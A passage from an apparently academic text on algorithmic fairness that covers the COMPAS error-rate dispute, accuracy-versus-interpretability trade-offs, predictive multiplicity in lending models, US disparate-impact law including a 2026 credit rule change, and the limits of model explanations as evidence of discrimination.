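In a group of N people, pN reoffend. The tool labels a share 1 − FNR of them high-risk, which makes pN(1 − FNR) correct high-risk labels. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing that number by (1 − p)N, the number of people who don't reoffend, gives the false-positive rate:

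FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false-negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. This is because, when PPV and FNR are fixed, the false-positive rate is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. For example, if two groups of 700 people both have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.4, the group with the higher base rate will have the higher false-positive rate.

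| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 350 | 210 |
| Reoffend, high-risk label | 210 | 126 |
| Don't reoffend | 350 | 490 |
| Don't reoffend, high-risk label | 90 | 54 |
| False-positive rate | 90/350 = 25.7% | 54/490 = 11.0% |

A high-risk label is right 70 percent of the time in both groups. But someone who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to get that label if they belong to the group with the higher base rate of reoffending.

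A developer can remove this inequality only by creating another. If both groups had a false-positive rate of 25.7 percent and a false-negative rate of 40 percent, a high-risk label would be right 70 percent of the time in the group with the higher base rate and only 50 percent in the other. The developer could instead keep the PPV at 0.7 and set both false-positive rates at 11.0 percent, but the tool would then miss 74 percent of reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate, compared with 40 percent in the other.

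The identity also applies to loans, with approval in place of the high-risk label and repayment in place of reoffending. The share who would repay is 57.5 percent among the newcomers and 67.5 percent among the settled residents. Because these shares differ while approval has the same predictive value for both groups, the lender's error rates could not all have been the same for both.

### The COMPAS dispute

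Chouldechova wrote the paper in response to a public argument about COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that Northpointe sold to American criminal courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have been rated low-risk.

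Northpointe replied that COMPAS had predictive parity, and Flores and colleagues found that its scores were calibrated. Chouldechova confirmed the claims using ProPublica's data, which covered two years of outcomes for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants scored in 2013 and 2014. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, had predictive parity for cutoffs of 4 or above on its ten-point scale, and had unequal error rates at every cutoff.

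The recorded reoffending rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. By the identity, if predictive values and false-negative rates had been equal across the two groups, the false-positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

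The imbalance remains at a cutoff of 7, which some critics said would have been fairer than ProPublica's cutoff of 4. Chouldechova adds that such a high cutoff is hard to reconcile with the reasons for using these tools because, by published estimates, missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio reflects a value judgement, as the lender's threshold does.

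ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which measure of fairness to use, and more data could not have settled that. A judge has reason to want a high-risk label to indicate the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, while a defendant who would not reoffend has reason to want the same chance of avoiding that label as anyone else who would not reoffend.

### What a policymaker does and does not have to choose

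Anyone who uses an imperfect predictor on groups with different base rates has to accept that at least one of its predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate will differ between the groups. The theorem that proves this doesn't determine which inequality is worst.

The harm caused by unequal error rates depends partly on what happens to people labelled high-risk. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy that gives people with this label the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups then equals the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. If the two penalties in the worked example were two years apart, people in the group with the higher base rate who would not reoffend would serve about three and a half months longer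 on average. With a smaller difference in penalties, the same errors would do less harm. American federal courts use another tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to direct help towards people at high risk, so a false positive there may be closer to a benefit than a punishment.

The theorem's base rates are calculated from recorded outcomes, but arrest records can reflect police choices as well as crime. If the records exaggerate the difference between groups, part of the conflict comes from the target variable, and better measurement would reduce it.

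Philosophers have tried to remove the conflict by changing the definitions. Fabian Beigang argued in 2023 that causal methods can adjust predictive parity and error-rate balance so that one model can always satisfy both, without losing the intuitive appeal of either. The identity still holds for the original measures, so anyone who cares about the original false-positive rate would need to be persuaded that the adjusted rate better measures the unfairness they object to.

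### One predictor, several policies

A 2018 study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues was more encouraging for policymakers. They trained a model on several hundred thousand past cases to predict which defendants would miss a court date if released. New York judges were supposed to base bail on that risk.

Nobody knows how the defendants whom judges kept in jail would have behaved if released. The researchers partly got round this by comparing judges who received similar cases but differed in leniency. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and had the model pick which of them to jail until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate. They could then compare the model's choices with the stricter judge's results.

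In the researchers' simulations, a policy that followed the model's ranking could jail as many people as the judges did and cut missed court dates by about a quarter, or leave missed court dates unchanged and jail about 42 percent fewer people. When the researchers required equal release rates for all racial groups and kept the judges' overall jailing rate, missed court dates still fell by about 23 percent. An official could therefore use one predictor to compare roughly how different policies would affect jail numbers, missed hearings and racial balance.

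Simulations of what would happen if judges followed the ranking show that the judges' decisions were far from the best available on these three measures, so a court could at first improve on one without sacrificing another. Once it has made those improvements, it still has to choose how to trade the measures off against each other.

### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Grote and Buchholz write in *Shaking up the dogma* that they know of no proof that the most accurate models are too complex to read, though many philosophers and computer scientists assume this. The conflict between fairness measures, by contrast, has been proved. A similar proof for accuracy and interpretability would be hard to construct because interpretability has several vague definitions, unlike accuracy, which is precisely defined.

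What mathematics does establish is weaker, as Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, sets out. Let H be all the models a developer could fit, and let H_C be the ones that meet some requirement, such as being simple enough to read. Every model in H_C is also in H, so

lowest error in H_C ≥ lowest error in H

An interpretable model can be nearly as accurate as the best model available. Fazelpour defines the accurate models as those whose error is within a small margin ε of the lowest possible. Requiring interpretability reduces accuracy by more than ε only if none of these models is interpretable. The same reasoning applies to requiring fairness.

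The loan model has a readable alternative of this kind, a scorecard that gives an applicant 5 points for a steady income, 3 for low debt and 2 for long residence, and grants the loan at 6 points or more. The scorecard has no interaction term, so anyone can add up the points, yet it makes the same decision as the original formula for all eight kinds of applicant. Ana gets 5 points and Ben gets 2, so neither gets the loan.

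Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that interpretable models are often as accurate as complex ones, and that institutions should therefore use them for important decisions instead of explaining complex models after the fact. Her main example was COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest using a secret formula. She presented a model with three if-then rules, based mainly on age and number of past offences, and reported that it was as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could check these rules by hand and would not need an approximate explanation of the formula.

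Grote and Buchholz stress that Rudin's claim is limited to tabular data, meaning records with a modest number of meaningful features, such as credit files and criminal histories. Photographs and text fall outside it because a single pixel or word means little alone, and complex neural networks usually predict best on them.

The evidence on tabular data has also changed since 2019. Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2025 that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, outperformed carefully tuned tree-based models on datasets of up to 10,000 records. They compared it mainly with other complex models, so their results don't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by using a scorecard. But a lender can't rely on an old comparison to show that its simple model is as accurate as any other. It has to fit both simple and complex models to its own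 records and compare them, which takes little effort.

The evidence on whether readable models help people is mixed. Grote and Buchholz discuss experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in which participants could follow a simple model's predictions better than a complex one's but made no better decisions and failed to correct its mistakes. In a 2024 study by Kaur and colleagues, people who used interpretable models became overconfident in output that was obviously wrong. Most participants in this line of research were students or online workers with no experience of the task and little at stake, so the results may not apply to credit officers who use the same scorecard every day. The results also don't measure the value of a readable model to a court or a refused applicant, who wants to inspect the rule rather than make predictions with it.

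### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

Rudin's argument depends on predictive multiplicity, the existence of several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. When outcomes are hard to predict, many different models make about the same number of mistakes. Because there are so many, they are likely to include a simple one and may also include a fairer one.

Suppose the lender has lowered its threshold to 0.50 because it counts the harm of refusing good borrowers. In the example, 200 applicants score exactly 0.50. Half are settled residents like Ben, with neither a steady income nor low debt, and half are newcomers with low debt but no steady income. The lender can afford to accept only 100 of them. One model gives more weight to residence and accepts the settled residents, while another gives more weight to debt and accepts the newcomers.

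| | Model that favours residence | Model that favours low debt |
|---|---|---|
| Loans granted | 600 | 600 |
| Defaults expected | 190 | 190 |
| Newcomers approved | 50% | 75% |
| Settled residents approved | 100% | 75% |

Both models lead to the same number of loans and the same expected number of defaults, but only one has equal approval rates. A developer who fitted only one model would probably never learn that the other existed. A newcomer refused by the model that uses length of residence would learn from its explanation that their short residence had counted against them, but not that the lender could have ignored it without making fewer loans or expecting more defaults.

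Multiplicity also makes it harder for the lender to justify a refusal. If two models are equally accurate and only one accepts Ben, the lender can't say that accuracy required it to refuse him. It needs another reason for choosing the model that rejects him.

### From measures to values

Fazelpour objects to treating trade-offs between models as conflicts between values. The philosopher Alex London, for example, has argued that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine, and Babic and three colleagues wrote in 2021 that institutions allocating scarce resources may have to accept less accuracy to achieve procedural fairness. London and Babic's group both assume that a less accurate model leads to less accurate decisions. Fazelpour gives three reasons to doubt this.

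Accuracy and fairness can appear to conflict when accuracy is measured against the wrong outcome. In an American health-care model that predicted spending, fairness to Black patients seemed to conflict with accuracy only because the developers had measured accuracy against spending. If they had measured it against illness, the fairer model could also have been the more accurate one. When a trade-off appears, Fazelpour would therefore inspect the target variable before debating how much accuracy to give up.

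Whether fairness conflicts with accuracy in the loan model similarly depends on what accuracy means. If the lender removes residence and refits the model, newcomers with a steady income and high debt, like Ana, score 0.65 and get loans. The lender now refuses 39 percent of the newcomers who would repay, close to the 41 percent for settled residents. Its expected profit falls from 90,000 to 80,000 euros, because loans to Ana's group lose money on average. But the model becomes more accurate in the ordinary sense, with wrong predictions falling from 320 to 300, because most people in Ana's group repay. It also no longer satisfies predictive parity, since 70 percent of approved newcomers repay, compared with 80 percent of approved settled residents.

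Fazelpour also argues that people and models often make decisions together. A credit officer who understands a slightly less accurate model may notice its mistakes and overrule it, and so may make better decisions than with a more accurate model that nobody could follow. Human and model errors can also offset or compound each other. A model that is fair when tested alone may produce unfair decisions when officials apply it selectively.

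The last reason is that effects change over time. An update can make a model more accurate overall but worse on the cases where staff had learned to trust it. Relaxing lending standards for a disadvantaged group may leave the group worse off if many of the new borrowers default and damage their credit records. In these cases, considering consequences makes the choice harder, and Fazelpour accepts that the wider view reveals new conflicts as well as removing old ones.

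In a later article on discrimination law, Kleinberg and other colleagues claim that algorithms let people "precisely quantify trade-offs among society's different goals". The bail menu is that precise about jailing rates and missed court dates, but much less so about justice or public safety, which also depend on what judges do with the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues do say that outsiders must be able to examine the target variable, the features and the training objective. Fazelpour would add records of how staff use the model and how the institution manages updates.

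Grote and Buchholz challenge a different assumption, shared by Nyrup and other philosophers, that developers can settle trade-offs only by appealing to moral or social values. In their view, a trade-off is genuine only if the two aims cannot both be satisfied and the choice between them is hard, with neither option clearly better. If either condition fails, developers can settle the matter using only their knowledge of the task.

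Rudin's tabular cases fail the first condition, since one model is both accurate and readable. A system for classifying breast lesions more or less fails it too. The system compares parts of a mammogram with typical examples, as a radiologist would, and comes close to the best available accuracy. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fails the second condition. Researchers want accurate predictions that they can test in the laboratory, and nobody yet understands protein folding well enough to offer a readable model, so accuracy clearly comes first. Grote and Buchholz are briefly sceptical of Fazelpour's point about people and models working together, because they think the experiments on it are too weak.

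Their argument works for the scorecard, which makes the same decisions as the lender's formula and is easier to read, so preferring it requires no moral reflection. The argument works less well when somebody has to decide what the task is. Grote and Buchholz require the purpose of a model to be well specified, but for a loan or bail decision, people make most of the value judgements when they specify that purpose. The lender cannot determine from facts about prediction whether 10,000 euros of profit is worth more than equal treatment of newcomers who would repay.

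### How disparate-impact law raises the question

American discrimination law has a procedure for presenting an institution with that choice. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and federal regulators began applying it to credit in 1977, calling it the "effects test".

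A disparate-impact case has three stages. The person challenging a rule must show that it disproportionately harms a protected group. The institution may then show that the rule serves a legitimate business need. The institution can still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need. The official commentary on the credit rules allowed a practice with unequal effects only if it served a legitimate purpose for the lender that could not "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less unequal effects.

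If newcomers belonged mainly to a few national origins, a court might apply this to the loan model. Residence would be a proxy for national origin, and approval rates of 25 and 50 percent would be evidence of unequal effect. The lender would reply, correctly, that residence predicts repayment. The court would then have to ask whether the lender could do as well without it. At the threshold of 0.50, it plainly could, because two models performed identically and one had equal approval rates. At 0.65, removing residence reduces profit by a ninth, so the answer depends on what "reasonably" and "as well" mean, and the lender would have to defend its figure in public.

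Fazelpour notes that legal scholars see this comparison between business need and fairness as the central question in a disparate-impact case. Predictive multiplicity makes the comparison more demanding because a lender that fits models can generate hundreds of alternatives in an afternoon, whereas one with a written lending policy could plausibly say it had no alternative available.

### The 2026 change to US credit rules

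Federal credit regulation has not included this test since 21 July 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, published the change on 22 April 2026 as *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for an effects test. The rule also narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

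Intentional discrimination remains unlawful, including through some uses of proxies. The new commentary covers neutral criteria that stand in for protected characteristics if a lender "designed or applied" them intending to favour or disadvantage people. A lender would still break the law by keeping the residence feature to exclude immigrants, but under the CFPB's reading it could keep the feature because it predicts repayment, even if the lender knew about an equally profitable model that accepted more newcomers. The duty to send adverse action notices is unchanged.

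The CFPB mainly argues that the regulation has to match the words of the Act. The bureau also relied on the fact that the Supreme Court has never held that every discrimination statute allows disparate-impact claims, according to the law firm Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. The rule carries out an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to eliminate the doctrine. It drew roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

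The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group whose lawyers are suing over the rule, makes the opposing case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. House and Senate committee reports in the 1970s said that the *Griggs* approach should apply to credit. Regulators and courts accepted this for about fifty years, and Congress amended the Act several times without objecting. In 1994 the Justice Department and other federal agencies jointly confirmed this position.

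Both sides appeal to *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims about housing. The Court said that a discrimination law covers such claims when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to the actor's state of mind, and when this reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling, which describes a result. The credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but has no such phrase, which helps the CFPB. The legislative history and the long acceptance of the test help the bureau's opponents, and the Court gave weight to a similar history in the housing case. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a borrower can still ask a judge to reject the bureau's view. Greenberg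 Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* says it is unclear whether judges will agree with the bureau.

Lenders also argue, on policy grounds, that a test based on effects pushes them to adjust their models until the numbers for each race look right, which would itself be discrimination. That danger is real if a lender uses race to set the threshold, but much smaller if it compares several models that don't use race and, among those that perform equally well, picks the one with the smallest racial disparity. Opponents of the rule reply that intent is very hard to prove when a model comes from a fitting procedure, because the procedure has no intent. A lender could leave a damaging proxy in its model by never looking for it.

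### What survives, and the lawsuits

Mortgages and other loans secured on a home still fall under the Fair Housing Act, and *Inclusive Communities* still binds the courts. But federal agencies are withdrawing from enforcement here too. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations (Federal Register, 2026). Courts would then have to work out the test without them, as Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

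State law is now the main protection for car loans, credit cards and personal loans like Ana's. The NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that unequal effects may be unlawful there. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields.

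Opponents have brought two federal lawsuits against the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the rule contradicts the Act, that the bureau did not adequately answer the comments, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written on behalf of the plaintiffs' lawyers, describes this second suit.

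New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents lenders, asked a federal court to strike it down on 3 September 2026. Romero (2026) summarises the complaint in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association says that, under the rule, a challenger can rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants and need not show that the gap is large. It argues that the rule violates equal protection and conflicts with federal law.

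It also objects that, in housing and home lending, the rule requires the business to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. Under federal law, it says, the challenger must prove that one did. With a machine-learning model, the burden of proof may decide the case, because fitting alternative models requires the old loan records, which the lender has and the borrower may not.

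## Using an explanation as evidence of discrimination

A borrower who suspects discrimination usually has no access to the lender's records, only the refusal and whatever explanation came with it. The lender can truthfully tell Ana that she would have got the loan with low debt, or that she would have got it with long residence. These explanations are very different as evidence. Debt is an ordinary concern for a lender, while length of residence is a possible proxy for migration background, because someone who has just arrived in a country can't have lived there long. The lender chooses which explanation to send, and if Ana receives only the one about debt, she has no reason to suspect discrimination.

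Reading more letters wouldn't necessarily help. In the earlier example of 400 newcomers and 400 settled residents, the lender refuses 300 of the newcomers. It can tell the 100 with a steady income and high debt that low debt would have been enough. It can tell the 100 with low debt but no steady income that a steady income would have been enough, and the 100 with neither that both together would have been enough. All 300 letters are true, but none mentions residence, which accounts for the whole difference in approval rates because the two groups are otherwise alike.

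A regulator who counted approvals instead of reading the letters would find the difference at once. The usual American measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the other group. Here it is 25 percent divided by 50 percent, or 0.5. Lenders often treat 0.8 as the lowest acceptable value, according to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study of credit models by the non-profit FinRegLab and Stanford University researchers. An outcome test like this requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it does not show what caused the difference or whether the lender has a lawful reason for it.

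### Why a zero proves little

Many researchers have used explanations of models to look for discrimination. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, collected 175 articles and sorted their claims about explanation and fairness into seven types. One common claim is that LIME or SHAP can show whether a model is fair by measuring how much it relies on a protected characteristic such as race or gender. Some of the articles treat a low attribution for that characteristic as a guarantee that groups will have equal approval rates.

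Deck and colleagues reply that a low attribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for such equality. The loan formula has no term for migration background, so an attribution program that tests the formula directly will always give that characteristic a zero, even though newcomers get loans half as often as settled residents. An investigator who changes only the protected characteristic and reruns the application will also miss this disparity. If the lender's files recorded migration background, switching Ana's entry would leave her score at 0.60, because her short residence would still be in the file.

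Real data contain many more proxies. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) mentions postcode as a proxy for race, length of credit history for age, and university for gender. A model can also infer a characteristic from several features that are each only loosely related to it, in which case each attribution may look harmless on its own.

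Relying on a zero also involves a moral assumption. Deck and colleagues cite the argument that if ignoring the protected characteristic is enough for fairness, any remaining group differences must come from people's own choices and not from injustice. That is implausible for the newcomers, who could not have chosen to live locally for the past ten years.

Approval rates can be equal even when migration background directly affects the score. Suppose the lender added 0.10 to every newcomer's score to make up for the 0.10 they can't earn through residence. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 50 percent. An American lender probably couldn't do this, because the law generally forbids it to consider national origin in a credit model. The example still shows that a model that ignores a protected characteristic can have a large disparity, and that using the characteristic can remove it.

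### What a non-zero attribution shows

An attribution program may assign part of a score to a characteristic that the model never uses, as in the earlier example of home ownership. Suppose the files record migration background but the formula still ignores it, and Ana is one of the newcomers. Her SHAP attributions, measured against the average of all 800 applicants, then depend on how the program fills in missing values.

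| How the program fills in missing values | Residence | Migration background |
|---|---|---|
| From all applicants | −0.05 | 0 |
| From similar applicants only | −0.025 | −0.025 |

Migration background makes a difference to who gets a loan, even though the formula doesn't contain it. A claimant might mistake the −0.025 for proof that the formula contains her migration background, and the lender might mistake the zero for proof that migration background makes no difference to who gets a loan. Anyone who offers such a number as evidence has to say how the program calculated it.

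Even when a model does use a protected characteristic, the use isn't always unfair. Deck and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts success at college from standardised test scores. Some students can pay for coaching and retake the test, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A model given the student's group can adjust for this, while one without it may underrate students who had fewer chances. Whether the law permits the adjustment depends on the characteristic, the decision and the country, and the attribution contains none of that information.

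### When the lender writes the explanation

The lender also has a stake in what Ana concludes. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes situations like hers from cooperative ones, such as a company working with doctors on a tool to detect skin cancer. The company and the doctors both want to find the tool's faults, whereas a bank that has refused someone a loan expects that the applicant may use its explanation against it.

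Bordt and colleagues argue that an explanation can serve its legal purpose of helping an applicant contest a decision only if it is true. But they say a complicated model has no single true explanation, so a bank can look through many plausible ones and send one that is hard to contest. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant.

They also built a small artificial dataset with two groups of people and calculated SHAP attributions for one member of the first group. When they changed the reference data from that group alone to the whole dataset, almost all of the attribution moved from one feature to another. The lender could similarly choose to compare newcomers only with other newcomers, which might sound fair. None of them has a long residence, so residence would get an attribution of zero for all of them. A deceptive owner can go further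 and produce explanations that make an unfair model look harmless.

Without access to the model, a regulator can't tell whether the explanations have anything to do with the decisions. If it can submit test cases and see the results, it can check, but Bordt and colleagues point out that it can then test the decisions for discrimination directly. They conclude that the explanations are then redundant, and that explanations in such disputes are of very limited use or even harmful.

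This argument is persuasive for explanations that the lender designs itself, but a legislature or regulator can take away some of the lender's choices. If lenders had to report every change that would have reversed a refusal by itself, Ana would learn that both her debt and her residence mattered. That rule would work badly for a model with a hundred counterfactuals per person, but a regulator could instead name features that it considers likely proxies and require lenders to report the effect of each. It could also specify the reference applicants. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to leave less room for manipulation, although they knew of no research that had tested this where the parties have opposing interests.

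Explanation methods can still be useful to a regulator that has access to the model. The regulator can try every combination when there are three features, but with several hundred it needs some way to decide where to look. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, but they care that the examiner, not the owner, designs and runs them.

### Finding the source of a disparity

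FinRegLab and the Stanford researchers tested how well explanation tools do that job. Using credit bureau records from a representative sample of American consumers between 2009 and 2017, they built two simple models and two complex ones. Some of the seven technology companies in the study contributed their own models. The records didn't include race or ethnicity, so the researchers estimated who belonged to a minority. They set each model's approval threshold to give a predicted default rate of 5 percent among approved applicants. At those thresholds, the adverse impact ratios of the researchers' four models ranged from 0.66 to 0.81. Blattner and colleagues think lenders' own models would probably have smaller disparities, because lenders test and revise them for years.

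The companies applied their tools to the models, and the researchers added open-source programs, including versions of SHAP and LIME. Each tool had to list the ten features that contributed most to the disparity. To check a list, the researchers changed the mix of applicants until a listed feature, such as past bankruptcies, had the same distribution in both groups, then measured the ratio again. In a model made of many decision trees, doing this for one listed feature raised the ratio by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.04 for a feature picked at random. Doing it for the top three raised the ratio by 0.24, compared with 0.10.

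The better tools accounted for both how closely a feature was related to minority status and how much it affected the model's predictions. They beat the random choice about 90 percent of the time. Tools that didn't measure a feature's importance to the model beat it no more than half the time. Some of these looked only for features that could predict minority status, but even an excellent proxy may do little harm if the model hardly uses it.

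The best tools had almost eight of their ten features in common on the simple models and fewer than six on the complex ones. A regulator and a lender could therefore both use good tools and still disagree about the causes. However, much of the difference between the tools' results disappeared when the researchers grouped related features, such as different measures of late mortgage payments.

Changing the applicant mix for one feature also changes related features. For example, people with fewer bankruptcies tend to have fewer missed payments. The researchers therefore ran another test that changed only the ten listed features. In a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, the gap between the groups' average predictions shrank from 0.57 to 0.05 standard deviations. In the tree-based model, it shrank only from 0.57 to 0.51, probably because a complex model can get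 much the same information from dozens of related features.

This would also explain why it didn't help to remove the features at the top of the lists, as some companies recommended. The retrained models had disparities about as large as before and were often much worse at predicting default. Automated searches tried many alternative models, in some cases with fairness as one of the fitting goals. They reduced the disparity with a smaller loss of accuracy, and the improvement carried over to a new sample with more minority applicants. A list of causes may therefore help a regulator establish where a disparity comes from, but a lender that only deletes the listed features hasn't shown that it looked seriously for a fairer model.

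The study has limits as evidence for court. The credit bureau hid the exact descriptions of many features, so the companies couldn't use much knowledge of lending to interpret them, and nobody knew the true causes of the disparities. The companies were also working cooperatively to find the disparities. Their success is a reason to give such tools to an investigator, but not a reason to trust a list from a lender that doesn't want disparities found.

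### Whether people notice an unfair model

Lenders often have an employee review a model's output, and an explanation might help that employee notice discrimination before it affects an applicant. Goyal and colleagues tested this by asking online participants to predict whether borrowers on a lending website would repay on time. The researchers had trained the model to be biased against women. In each round, participants saw ten applicants, and the model predicted timely repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw a university instead, which might be a women's college. Some in each group also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction.

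The charts helped people notice the bias when gender was one of the features, but not when the bias worked through the university. In both cases, people with charts accepted more of the model's biased predictions, and their own decisions became less fair. An explanation can apparently make a prediction more convincing even to someone who has seen that the model is unfair.

After the first round, the researchers told participants that the model was biased. They also told some of those who saw universities how strongly each one was associated with women. People who received both facts became better at recognising the unfairness, as did people who were told of the bias and had the charts. They then predicted timely repayment for more of the disadvantaged applicants. A credit officer who sees length of residence in an explanation of Ana's score may likewise see no problem with it until somebody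 tells them the approval rates or that newcomers all have short residences.

People who notice unfairness don't necessarily correct it well. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, in which people who thought a model was less fair overrode it more often, including when this made the results less fair.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) gave people information about groups from the start. Forty-eight people without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole to candidates from a partly artificial dataset. The researchers had given both sexes and both ethnic groups in the dataset the same range of criminal records. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a display of the AI's ethnic bias. Participants showed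 significantly less ethnic and sex bias when they saw the display than when they decided alone.

The display itself may account for only a small part of the improvement in fairness. The researchers had balanced the recommendations so that they favoured no group, and adding the display made decisions only marginally fairer than the recommendations alone did. The bias figures came from a random number generator, so the experiment measured how people react to a warning about bias and couldn't test whether such a display would expose bias in a real model.

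### What an authority can check for itself

Deck and colleagues report that some researchers think fairness audits don't need explanations. An authority investigating Ana's lender could instead use records of decisions, design documents or access to the model, each of which would settle a different part of the case.

| Evidence | What the authority could learn | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
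| Refusal letters | Changes in debt or income that would have reversed each refusal | Whether residence mattered |
| Decisions, with each applicant's group | The lender approves 25 percent of newcomers and 50 percent of settled residents | What causes the difference |
| Design documents | Why the lender used residence, and which alternatives it considered | What the designers overlooked or left out |
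| Permission to submit test cases | Long residence would reverse 100 refusals of newcomers | How well residence predicts repayment |
| Code and old loan records | Without residence, expected profit falls from 90,000 to 80,000 euros | Whether the lender meant to exclude newcomers |

Outcome tests require data on group membership, which lenders may not have. An authority that estimates membership, as the FinRegLab researchers did, will put some people in the wrong group. If it can submit test cases, it can avoid this problem by using its own reference population with known group membership. This also prevents the lender from choosing the comparison. Bordt and colleagues don't claim that test cases can answer every legal question, and they leave how many they can answer to further research.

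With the code and the old loan records, an authority could retrain the model without residence and measure how much accuracy it lost. This matters wherever less discriminatory alternatives are legally relevant, as they were under American credit regulations until July 2026. But the authority may lack the resources to do this if a large team built the system. The lender will also have made many defensible technical choices that affected the result, and an outsider would struggle to show that any one of them was wrong. Design documents, including those the EU's AI Act requires, take less work to read and would matter most in a case about intent, but Bordt and colleagues worry that they may give an appearance of objectivity without being of much use.

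Comparing approval rates also doesn't reveal unfairness in the explanations themselves. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of this research, argues that such unfairness should be treated as a separate problem from unfair decisions. If a lender's explanations were much less accurate for newcomers than for settled residents, newcomers would be less likely to spot an error in their files, even if both groups had equal approval rates. To detect this, an authority would have to compare the accuracy of the explanations for each group. The survey also criticises earlier work for overlooking that post-hoc methods can't reliably certify a model's fairness when they are limited to submitting inputs and observing outputs.

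An individual applicant has none of these powers, but applicants can pool what they know. If Ana found several settled residents who had got loans despite having a steady income and high debt like hers, this would suggest that something other than debt had led to her refusal. The lender's letter would then be useful to her, because it gave debt as the reason and the lender would have to explain why it had lent to the others with the same debt.

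## What European law entitles a person to be told

A refusal letter that mentions only debt tells Ana little about how the lender's model treats her, but in the European Union she can ask for more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives her a right to information about automated decisions. New consumer credit rules give her a more specific right to an explanation of a credit assessment. The EU's AI Act contains another right, though it may add little in a case like hers.

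### The wording of the GDPR and an early dispute

Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person see the data that an organisation holds about her. Under Article 15(1)(h) she can also find out whether the organisation makes automated decisions and, at least where it does, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decisions' significance and likely consequences for her. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide this information about automated decisions without being asked when it obtains her data.

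Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person express their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

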